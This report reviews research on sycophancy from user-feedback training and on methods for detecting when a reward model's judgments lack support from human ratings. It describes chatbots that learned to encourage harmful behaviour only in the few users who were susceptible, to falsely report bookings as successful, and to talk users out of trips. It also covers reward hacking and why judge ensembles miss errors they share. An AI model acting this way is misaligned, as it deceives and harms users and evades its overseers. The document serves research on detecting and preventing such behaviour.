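Real scores vary within each group. Under light training, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the difference between the two groups' average scores, but under heavy training, a few flattering replies with very high scores can matter more than the averages.

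To test how often judges reward agreement with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken belief, such as a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer, to questions with known answers. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available judges. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies then increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Although the judges scored corrections higher on most questions, training would still make an agent worse on many.

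How often raters choose agreement is a poor guide to whether a judge will score it higher. Suppose raters compare one agreeing reply with each of ten corrections equally often. They prefer it to nine of them 60% of the time, but prefer it to the tenth, which is outstanding, only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons. In a Bradley-Terry judge that fits the data exactly, the difference between two replies' scores equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first to the second. The agreeing reply's score minus a correction's score therefore averages (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 = −0.09, so the judge scores the corrections slightly higher on average.

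Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a taste for agreement in the ratings themselves. They used three public collections of human choices between replies:

- In HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, paid crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request.
- In Chatbot Arena, ordinary users voted on replies to their questions on an open website.
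- In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four replies, in a project designed to capture a variety of values.

The team's main concern was that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, so they had a language model record whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The model's labels matched the majority of three human labellers in 92% of 299 checked examples. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

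| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But in Chatbot Arena, people strongly preferred responses that confirmed their invalid claims about morals and relationships. Their preference for agreement was also about twice as strong on high-stakes matters as on low-stakes ones.

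*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an older analysis of HH-RLHF that found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. The two findings are compatible, because a weak preference can still be one of the best predictors if all the others are weak too. Because many of the users' claims are valid, a judge could also learn that agreement is good in general, and then reward it even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a judge on the data to test it.

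Sycophancy can also arise without human ratings. One team had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, then trained a small model using judges prompted with those instructions. Agents trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for agents trained to show the opposite values. The team deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. In another test, putting a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any training.

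The strongest evidence against blaming ratings for sycophancy comes from Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They used three measures of sycophancy to test three open models after each stage of training. After learning only from ordinary text and example conversations, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

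This makes it hard to argue that ratings are the main source of sycophancy in these models. But the models had only three to eight billion parameters, and larger models had written many of the example conversations. Those larger models had gone through preference training, so human ratings may have influenced the small models indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The developers also trained the small models on fixed sets of preferences, whereas Meta and OpenAI were using reactions from people talking to the chatbot about their own lives.

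*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a study with live users, suggests which way such reactions push. In it, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, one was instructed to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the version with no special instructions 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

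People gave the accuracy-first version an average of 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. They also found it less respectful and less trustworthy. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. A judge trained on these ratings would push an agent away from blunt accuracy, though perhaps not towards more flattery. Naveed and Fain note that people may have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its disagreement. If so, a developer could fix much of the problem by making the chatbot more tactful.

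### Learning which users will reward bad advice

An agent that gets its rewards from users can treat some users differently from others, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small chatbot on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users played by other language models. They used KTO, which doesn't need a separate judge.

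In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use or violence. When all the users gave thumbs up for encouragement, the chatbot soon learned to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond this way, and described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage that 2% and gave everyone else proper advice. It could still tell the groups apart when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

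The arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose 2% of conversations are with susceptible users, who approve only of encouragement, and the rest are with users who approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns approval in 98% of conversations, giving everyone encouragement earns it in 2%, and matching the advice to the user earns it in 100%. A developer who looked at average approval would see only a small improvement over giving everyone sound advice, and would have little reason to suspect anything.

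Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with mixed results. One was to add ordinary safety examples to the training data, but the harmful advice barely declined even when these made up three quarters of the data. The chatbot did score better on standard safety tests, but the scores exaggerated the improvement. Even before this remedy, the tests had barely detected the problem, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original.

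They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in one setting it led to a different kind of misconduct. The chatbot was supposed to book flights and other things for users, but its booking tool kept failing. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded when trained without the filter, but when trained with it, the chatbot instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go in such bad weather. That would be much harder for a person or a filter to recognise as misconduct.

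The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so the study doesn't show how many real people would reward such advice. It also used small models from 2024. Since then, Sharma and colleagues have found that real users give more thumbs up to some of the conversations most likely to mislead them. Nobody has shown that a deployed chatbot has learned to single out such users, though average scores and standard tests would be poor ways to detect this.

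### Users or trained raters?

Han and colleagues argue for learning from users rather than from hired raters, whom developers might turn to if they worry about these problems. Hired raters follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and those may not match what people want from a chatbot. Users know what they were trying to do and whether the reply helped. Their reactions also cost nothing to collect, and there are far more of them than any company could buy.

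Some evidence supports this view. Peng and colleagues trained judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters on users' follow-up messages. These judges outscored some conventional judges with 70 billion parameters on tests of picking the better reply. The researchers point out that users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong, so their reactions carry some information about accuracy too. Written complaints probably carry more of it than hearts do, because users explain what went wrong.

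The dispute also affects how to read Meta's results. The helpfulness score that fell by 16% came from a judge trained on hired annotators' choices. Someone who thinks users know best could argue that the extra hearts were a better measure of helpfulness than those choices. That argument works for a cheerful tone, which is a matter of taste, but not for saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello.

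The case for trained raters is that they can check facts, recognise a justified refusal and judge a reply they have no stake in. A user who holds a mistaken belief may reward a reply for sharing it. Shapira and colleagues therefore suspect that judges become more sycophantic when people rate replies to their own prompts than when independent raters rate them, but they haven't tested this. Hired raters are also harder to exploit. Williams and colleagues point out that the agent usually has no information about the rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. With a user, it can draw on the whole conversation.

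Paying raters isn't enough to get these benefits. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison, the overall preference for agreement was strongest in HH-RLHF, whose raters were paid but played the user. It was weakest in Community Alignment, where the annotators may have taken a more detached view. The three collections differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive, but the role raters are asked to play may matter more than whether they are paid.

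A reasonable compromise is to ask each group about what it can know. Users can say whether the reply answered their question, whether the tone suited them and, if someone asks them later, how things turned out. Trained raters can better judge accuracy and refusals. Neither group can reliably tell whether months of conversations with a chatbot are good for someone.

Both companies mixed the two kinds of signal, so the developer has to decide how much each should count. Han and colleagues thought their moderate version balanced the two well, with 9.7% more hearts and a 4% loss of helpfulness. Whether that was a good trade depends on what the chatbot is for, which they could not have learned from either set of ratings.

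## How can one tell that there are too few human ratings for a situation?

The simplest way is to count. Suppose people have rated eight of a chatbot's replies to tax questions, with six approvals and two disapprovals. If every approval rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the rate is

m = (approvals + 1) / (ratings + 2) = 7 / 10 = 0.70

and its standard deviation, which shows how far off it is likely to be, is

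√(m(1 − m) / (ratings + 3)) = √(0.21 / 11) = 0.14

The true rate could easily be 0.56 or 0.84. With a hundred times as many ratings (600 approvals and 200 disapprovals), the estimate is 0.75 and the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.015.

There may also be too few ratings even when none of them contains a complaint. If 10% of some kind of reply would draw a complaint, thirty ratings will contain no complaints 4% of the time. Thirty ratings without a complaint can therefore rule out only complaint rates above about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of ratings, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 ratings without a complaint, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

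### What counts as the same situation

Counting ratings works only if they concern the same situation as the new case, and someone has to decide which situations count as the same. Suppose a developer has 1,000 ratings of medical answers. 990 are for answers about colds, of which 891 are approvals, and ten are for answers about drug doses, of which two are approvals. If the developer treats all medical answers as one group, the approval rate is 0.89, give or take 0.01. There would seem to be enough ratings to judge a new answer about a dose, but the estimate from the ten ratings about doses is about 0.25, give or take 0.12.

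Splitting the ratings into finer groups soon leaves too few in each. Describing each reply by 15 yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a number, creates 32,768 possible groups. A developer with 20,000 ratings would have less than one per group on average, and almost every new case would look unfamiliar.

Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, discuss this trade-off for systems that send hard cases to a stronger model or a human expert. They group cases by the model's own prediction, with ten bands of confidence for each possible answer. This gives every group enough data, but for a learned judge, the top band would mix familiar replies that people reliably like with strange ones that happen to score highly.

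### Lack of data or disagreement among people?

A score of 0.5 can have two causes. Perhaps hundreds of people have rated similar replies and half of them approved. Or perhaps nobody has rated anything similar, and the judge has no basis for a higher or lower score. More ratings would help only if the cause is a lack of data. (The technical term for uncertainty from lack of data is epistemic, and for disagreement among people it is aleatoric.)

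One rating per reply isn't enough to tell whether people disagree about the replies or the judge needs more data. Suppose a judge gives 0.5 to each of 100 replies, and people approve 50 of them. Each reply might divide people evenly, or 50 of the replies might please everyone and the other 50 no one. Having a second person rate each reply would show which is true. If the replies divide people, the two raters will agree about half the time. If they don't, the raters will always agree, and a judge with more data could learn to tell the good replies from the bad. Peale and colleagues' method therefore requires several independent ratings of each case in the sample used to set it up.

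When developers summarise those ratings, it helps to record how many people gave each rating. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual training on comparisons treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. A judge can also learn something about where people will disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a judge that outputs a spread of possible ratings instead of a single number. That spread had several peaks more often for replies that had polarised human raters.

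Without repeated human ratings, a developer can estimate the two kinds of uncertainty by training several judges and comparing their scores. The calculation uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring a judge's uncertainty, gives the standard split:

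H(average score) = average of the judges' own H + disagreement between judges

Both sets of scores below average 0.5.

| Three judges' scores | Total | Average of the judges' own entropies | Disagreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 | 1 bit | 0.52 bits | 0.48 bits |

In the top row, all three judges predict that people will split evenly, so more ratings would probably change little. In the bottom row, the judges learned different things in training, which suggests that the ratings weren't enough to determine what they should predict.

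Whether it is worth splitting uncertainty into its two kinds depends on the data. Peale and colleagues found a large benefit on artificial data. On three real datasets with many human labels per item, however, the two kinds rose and fell together, and ranking cases by total uncertainty worked about as well once the model was calibrated. One of those datasets was ChaosNLI, in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another.

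*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) reports a clearer benefit on ChaosNLI, in an experiment that varied the number of human labels per item from zero to ten. With the same number of expert labels, choosing items by uncertainty due to lack of data removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing by total uncertainty removed 8.2. The advantage disappeared when fewer expert labels were available, and a simple rule based on the number of existing labels did just as well. Separating uncertainty due to lack of data from other uncertainty therefore seems to matter most when some situations have far fewer ratings than others, but counting ratings also works in those cases, provided there are ratings to count.

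The same experiment gives a reason not to rely on a judge's own report of how sure it is. The judge, a prompted language model, gave an average confidence above 90 out of 100. But its predictions of how people would divide were off by three times as much as chance variation among the human annotators could explain, and its confidence didn't track its errors.

### Training several judges

The most common detector is an ensemble, a set of judges trained separately for the same job:

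1. Train K judges on the same ratings, each from a different random starting point or on a different random sample.
2. Have all of them score the new reply.
3. Use the average, s̄, as the score and the standard deviation, u, as the uncertainty.

u = √[sum of (sₖ − s̄)² / (K − 1)]

Where ratings are plentiful, they force the judges towards the same answer. Elsewhere, each judge's score depends more on its random start.

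Judges trained on comparisons can appear to disagree when they don't, because adding the same amount to all of a judge's scores changes none of its predicted choices. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a training penalty to keep scores centred on zero. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that ten judges trained on the same data gave substantially different scores to the same replies, with an average variance above 4. Such a variance is hard to interpret without knowing how the scores were scaled and centred.

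Training and running K full-sized judges takes K times as much computation as one. Developers therefore often keep one language model fixed and train several small output layers on top of it, or train a small set of extra weights for each judge. They can also use dropout, which switches off a random part of a single model each time it scores a reply, and treat the scores as if they came from different judges.

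Small ensembles measure uncertainty only roughly. Hahami and colleagues note that the variance estimated from K judges has a typical relative error of √(2 / (K − 1)), which is 71% for five judges and still 32% for twenty.

The main weakness of relying on disagreement between judges is that they can agree and be wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found an early sign of this in judges of text summaries, all fine-tuned from one language model. They used the judges' disagreement to select 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000, but a judge trained on those comparisons was no more accurate than one trained on a random selection. Christiano and colleagues had seen mixed results from the same idea on games and simulated robots.

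To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human answers with those of a model trained on the full pool, which gave them the true probability of each answer. They then compared how much the judges disagreed on each case with how large the judges' error was. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that ordering the cases by disagreement and by error gave the same order. Gleave and Irving suspected that judges that start from the same language model are too similar.

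### Measuring distance from the rated cases

Another detector measures how far a new case is from the ones people have rated. It uses the hidden state h, the list of numbers from which a judge's last layer calculates the score. A table of numbers, the matrix H, records how much the rated cases cover each direction in the space of hidden states:

H = λI + sum of hᵢhᵢᵀ over the rated cases

The matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ is a small starting amount that stands in for ratings nobody has collected yet. (This λ has nothing to do with the penalty weight in reinforcement learning.) The uncertainty of a new case is then

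u = √(hᵀ H⁻¹ h)

Statisticians call the quantity under the square root "leverage". Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, λ = 1, and people have rated 99 cases with h = (1, 0) and none that involve the other direction. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal.

| New case | u |
|---|---|
| (1, 0), the direction rated 99 times | √(1/100) = 0.10 |
| (0.6, 0.8), partly in each direction | √(0.36/100 + 0.64/1) = 0.80 |
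| (0, 1), the direction never rated | √(1/1) = 1.00 |

After n ratings in the neglected direction, its u is 1/√(n + 1), so it falls from 1.00 to 0.71 after one rating and to 0.50 after three. This amounts to counting similar ratings, but nobody has to sort the cases into groups, because a partly similar case counts in part. For judges trained on comparisons, the formula uses the difference between the two replies' hidden states.

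Calculating u for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes about 17 million multiplications, while running a large language model takes billions. A developer can also calculate u before anyone gives a rating, because it depends on which cases people rate and not on what they decide. The developer can therefore easily estimate how much a planned batch of ratings would help.

The formula depends on how well the hidden state captures the differences that matter to people. If an answer with the right dose and one with the wrong dose have nearly the same hidden state, ratings of right answers will make the wrong one look familiar. The formula can also raise false alarms, for example over unusual formatting that wouldn't matter to people. If the developer updates the whole language model, every hidden state changes, so the developer has to recalculate H from all the rated cases.

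### Bayesian final layers

A Bayesian final layer leads to almost the same formula. It gives a probability to every possible list of weights, w, for turning the hidden state into a score, whereas an ordinary judge has just one list. Before training, lists with small weights are the most probable. Each rating then raises the probability of the lists that predicted it well and lowers the rest. The usual approximation to the probabilities after training is a bell curve around the best list.

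If many plausible lists of weights give a reply very different scores, the ratings don't determine its score. Suppose two replies both have z = 0, so the judge gives each a 0.5 chance of approval. If the standard deviation of z across the plausible lists is 0.2 for the first reply, scores within one standard deviation correspond to chances between 0.45 and 0.55. If it is 2 for the second, they correspond to chances between 0.12 and 0.88. An ordinary judge would give both replies the same score without showing this difference in uncertainty.

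Under the bell-curve approximation, the standard deviation of z is again √(hᵀ H⁻¹ h), but each rated case in H is now weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the judge's prediction for it. A case predicted at 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, while one at 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01, because an approval the judge already expected is little evidence of whether z should be 4 or 5. *RewardUQ* left these weights out because recalculating them during training takes a lot of computation, so the Bayesian layer it tested amounts to the leverage formula.

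According to Hahami and colleagues, this method takes much less compute than a full ensemble, because it needs only one run of the language model and one matrix-vector multiplication. Like feature distance, it can't detect errors in the hidden state, because it assumes the hidden state is correct and treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain.

### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

The detectors so far give a number that is larger for unfamiliar cases, but they don't promise anything about errors. Conformal prediction does. It gives a range that will contain the human rating with a chosen probability, however poor the judge is. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe the basic recipe. For a 90% interval and 99 replies that people have graded from 1 to 5, it works like this:

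1. Have the judge score the 99 replies, none of which it has trained on.
2. For each reply, calculate the gap between the judge's score and the human grade.
3. Sort the gaps and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. If the judge scores a new reply 3.4, the interval is 3.4 ± 0.8, or 2.6 to 4.2.

In general, with n graded replies and an allowed failure rate of α, the gap to use is at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the list sorted from smallest to largest. With 99 graded replies and an α of 10%, this is the 90th gap. If a new reply comes from the same source as those 99, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their statistics.

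The basic recipe can't detect unfamiliar cases, because every interval has the same width. Its guarantee also holds only on average. If 90% of replies are a common kind and the interval is right for 99% of those, it can be right for just 9% of the rest and still reach 90% overall.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to predict a series of quantiles, so that its intervals would be wider where it is less reliable. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the grade that 90% of ratings should fall below. During training, the penalty is 0.9 per point when a rating is above this prediction and 0.1 per point when it is below, which pushes the prediction up to the right level. The quantiles divide the grades into segments, and held-out ratings determine how many segments the interval must include. If the quantiles for a reply are close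 together, its interval is narrow.

Pan and colleagues tested several detectors by keeping the half of the replies with the lowest uncertainty and measuring how well the judge predicted their ratings (R²). For helpfulness ratings, R² was 0.357 for a random half, 0.378 for the basic recipe, 0.395 for an ensemble and 0.543 for their own method. The basic recipe did little better than random, as expected, because its intervals all have the same width. Some of their method's advantage may come from better predictions rather than better detection, since the methods also scored replies differently.

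A wide interval doesn't necessarily mean that more ratings would help, because people may disagree about such replies. Conformal intervals also suit grades better than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because when there are only two possible ratings, an interval can contain only one or both.

Sheng and colleagues tested nine conformal methods on prompted judges, aiming for intervals that contain the human grade 90% of the time. When GPT-4o mini judged the consistency of summaries, one method's intervals averaged only 0.69 points wide and contained the human grade 91% of the time. The results were much worse on four sets of reasoning problems. One method's intervals averaged 3.0 to 3.8 points wide on a scale that spans four points. Another's were narrower but contained the human grade only 69% to 79% of the time. The conformal guarantee rules out a shortfall that large if its conditions hold,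 so the set-up must have violated them. Each reasoning set had only about 200 examples, half of them used for calibration.

### RewardUQ's comparison

Most research teams pick one detector and test whether it improves the trained agent, which makes detectors hard to compare. *RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compares four of them directly:

- an ensemble of 20 small output layers on one fixed language model
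- an ensemble of eight judges, each with its own small set of extra weights throughout the model
- dropout, with 20 random patterns, in a model trained by direct preference optimisation
- a Bayesian final layer on a fixed model

The judges were trained on three collections of comparisons, with between 62,000 and 273,000 pairs each, and tested on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for judges. The team calculated an interval around the score of each reply in a pair and counted a prediction as confident if the two intervals didn't overlap. A good judge should often be confident when it is right and rarely when it is wrong.

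The team combined these rates into one ranking score. With T right predictions and F wrong ones, of which CT and CF were confident, it is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right, and is confident about 40 of those 80 and about 4 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its ranking score is 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37. Its confidence is useful for detecting mistakes, since it is confident two and a half times as often when it is right as when it is wrong. But a judge with the same accuracy that is confident about everything gets 80/84 − 20/36 = 0.40. So the ranking score can be higher for a judge that cannot detect its own mistakes. *RewardUQ* reduces this risk by first choosing settings that pass a calibration check, and it acknowledges that any single score involves trade-offs, but its rankings should be read with some caution.

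The Bayesian layer was the best detector in most settings, but the ensemble of output layers beat it on one of the three training collections. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of detector. Some judges started from a general model, and others from a specialised one already trained on about 26 million comparisons. The two detectors that keep the model fixed did much better with the specialised model. With the general model, they did worse than the two that adjust the whole model. This makes sense, because a fixed model's hidden state must already separate good replies from bad ones.

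Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the team attributes to overconfidence. The study didn't use any of the judges to train an agent, so it doesn't show how the detectors perform on replies designed to score well. For developers today, the most practical lesson is probably to find a good starting model before choosing a type of detector.

### Errors that judges share

Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work this out by dividing each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and an individual part u. For J judges,

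error variance of the average = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

The part of the error that judges share doesn't appear in the formula for their disagreement. Suppose two panels each have four judges, and every judge has an error variance of 1.

| | Shared part | Individual part | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar judges | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
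| Varied judges | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.325 |

The similar judges disagree much less, but their average has nearly three times the error variance. A developer who compared the panels by disagreement would trust the less accurate one.

If three judges all score a reply 0.9, its true quality may be 0.9, or it may be 0.4 with every judge scoring 0.5 too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can distinguish the two. Only evidence from outside the panel of judges, such as human ratings, can do that.

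In practice, judges share a lot of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine prompted language models and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

J / (1 + (J − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item.

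Choosing more accurate models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used leaderboard results for hundreds of models to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. More accurate models did so more often.

Afrin and Shihab measured the same thing for trained judges and found that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. But they had to use another model's scores as the measure of quality, and that model's mistakes can't be distinguished from errors that all four judges share, so the true number could be higher. In a separate test on school maths problems with known answers, averaging five judges still helped a little, by picking slightly better answers than single judges did and overrating them less. So there are good reasons to use several judges, but their agreement is weak evidence that a case is safe.

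### What changes when an agent trains on the scores

Shared errors matter more once the scores become an agent's reward. Suppose four judges have shared and individual errors of equal variance. The shared part is half of each judge's error variance, but averaging the scores shrinks only the individual part, so the shared part makes up 80% of the average's error variance. An agent trained on the average is therefore rewarded mostly for errors on which the judges agree, and the detector does not flag these. Lowering the reward wherever judges disagree would strengthen this effect, because the overrated replies that still earn a high reward would be the ones that all the judges overrate.

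Training also breaks the assumption behind conformal intervals, which is that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) describes this problem in a field where a model's predictions determine which molecules scientists test next. An agent that learns from a judge's scores creates the same kind of feedback loop. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts during training may make their intervals less reliable.

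In principle, a developer can correct for the shift by reweighting the held-out ratings. If the new agent writes some kind of reply ten times as often as the old one did, each rating of such a reply counts ten times. But reweighting can't help with a kind of reply that nobody has rated. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that these ratios are hard to calculate for complex outputs. It therefore limits the ratio in advance, so that the new agent can't do anything much more often than an older agent known to be safe.

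For example, suppose people rated 20,000 replies, and about 20 of them, or one in 1,000, were of a certain odd kind. If training raises that kind's share to 40%, the judge's scores for 40% of the agent's replies are based on only about 20 ratings. A limit of ten on the ratio of the new share to the old would have kept the share to 1%. Like a heavy KL penalty, that limit would also have held back an equally rare good habit, so the agent would need more rounds of rating and training to learn it.

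Even a perfect detector of missing data would not have flagged the goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned from heart reactions, because the judge had plenty of ratings for that situation. Those ratings measured something different from what the developers cared about.

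## What should be done with a case the judge is unsure of?

When a detector flags a reply as unlike anything people have rated, the developer's cheapest option is to keep the judge's score but trust it less. The developer can also get a verdict from a stronger model or, at greater expense, from a person.

### Trusting the score less

If several judges score the same reply, the developer can lower its score wherever they disagree:

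corrected score = average score − k × variance of the scores

Developers have usually treated k as a free setting to tune. Hahami and colleagues derive it from the KL penalty instead. They imagine an opponent who shifts weight towards the judges that gave low scores, but who pays λ for each unit of KL distance from equal weights. The worst the opponent can do is

corrected score = −λ log(average of exp(−score / λ))

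where λ is also the weight of the KL penalty on the agent. If the scores follow a bell curve, this equals the average minus the variance divided by 2λ, so k is 1 / (2λ). With a very large λ the result is the plain average, and with a very small one it is the lowest score any judge gave. Developers had already used all three rules, but as separate recipes.

Suppose eight of ten judges give a reply 1 and the other two give it 0, so the average is 0.8.

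| Penalty weight λ | Exact formula | Average minus variance / 2λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

In the last row, the variance shortcut gives the reply a lower score than any judge did, which can't be right. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate anything finer than a variance.

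The correction can change which reply training favours. Suppose all ten judges give a rival reply 0.6, and the starting agent is equally likely to write either reply. At λ = 0.2, training on plain averages favours the disputed reply by 2.7 to 1, while training on the exact corrected scores favours the rival by about 4 to 1.

This work is purely theoretical, and similar mathematics can support the opposite policy. Without the opponent, Hahami and colleagues get a formula that adds the variance term instead of subtracting it, so an uncertain reply earns a bonus. The reason to subtract it is that training selects for overrated replies, so a high but disputed score is more likely to be an error than the same score on a randomly chosen reply.

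Pan and colleagues reduce a score's influence on training instead of the score itself. Many training methods now generate a group of replies to each request and reward each reply by how many standard deviations its score lies above the group's average. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip. A good short reply scores 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20. The group's average is 9, so the long reply gets a reward of +1.66 and the short one gets −0.15.

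Their judge gives an interval with each score, and they convert its width into a noise variance N. Subtracting the average N from the group's variance leaves S, an estimate of the variance due to real differences in quality. The new reward is

S / (S + N) × (score − group average) / √S

Suppose N is 100 for the long reply and 2 for each of the other three. The group's variance is about 44 and the average N is 26.5, so S is 17.5. The long reply's reward drops to +0.39, which is a big improvement, but the short reply's reward gets slightly worse, at −0.21, because the group's average still includes the inflated 20.

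The paper's abstract reports less exploitation of the judge, but its experiments test only how well the judge predicts ratings. In the previous section's test on helpfulness ratings, the best rival methods came within 0.02 of the R² of the paper's method, so other detectors can provide most of the gain too.

Dividing is another way to lower a score. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses

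score / (1 + k × U)

where U combines the disagreement among an agent's own estimates of future reward with the disagreement among raters. Singha tested this in a grid world with a goal worth 10 and traps that appeared to be worth 4 but were harmful. On the largest grid, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes and the discounting agent 274 times, or 93.6% less. On the smallest grid, measuring both kinds of disagreement without discounting only reduced trap visits from 16.2 per episode to 13.5, while discounting nearly eliminated them.

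The raters in this experiment were three simple programs, and one of them gave erratic ratings specifically on the traps. Disagreement among the raters therefore marked the traps by design, but real raters can't be relied on to disagree on such cases.

Unlike subtraction, division also raises negative scores. If k × U is 4, a score of −10 becomes −2, so an uncertain bad action ranks above one with a certain score of −5. Singha's proofs assume positive scores, but the scores of a judge trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so the effect of dividing them would depend on an arbitrary choice of zero.

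### Agents that never try anything new

Lowering uncertain scores can stop an agent from improving. Suppose a familiar kind of reply is worth 0.7 and a new kind is worth 1.0. The judges' average scores are correct for both, but the judges disagree about the new kind, with a variance of 0.25. At λ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625, which lowers the new kind's score to 0.375, so training steers the agent away from it. The agent then stops writing such replies, so nobody rates them and the variance stays at 0.25.

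A few ratings can break this loop. In the previous section's leverage example, three ratings in a neglected direction halved the standard deviation, which cuts the variance to a quarter. The same reduction here would lower the penalty to about 0.16, and the new kind would win with a score of 0.84. Lowering scores works best as a temporary measure while the developer collects ratings.

Singha's results show that caution can slow an agent's progress. In the smallest grid, the discounting agent avoided the traps early on, but its reward rose sharply only around episode 400 of 500. Its average true return at the end was −4.0, much better than the ordinary agent's −19.8 but still far below the reward for reaching the goal.

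### Asking a stronger model

A developer who wants a better verdict on an uncertain case can send it to a larger model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small judge on 6,766 human comparisons. They measured its uncertainty by how far a new pair of replies was from those comparisons, using a formula similar to statistical leverage. This measure is meant to leave out disagreement among people, which a stronger model can't resolve. They sent pairs whose uncertainty was above a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons in writing before it answers.

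The table shows how often the combined system picked the better reply on two benchmarks. In the last column, the same number of pairs went to DeepSeek-R1, but they were chosen at random.

| Benchmark | Share sent | Most uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
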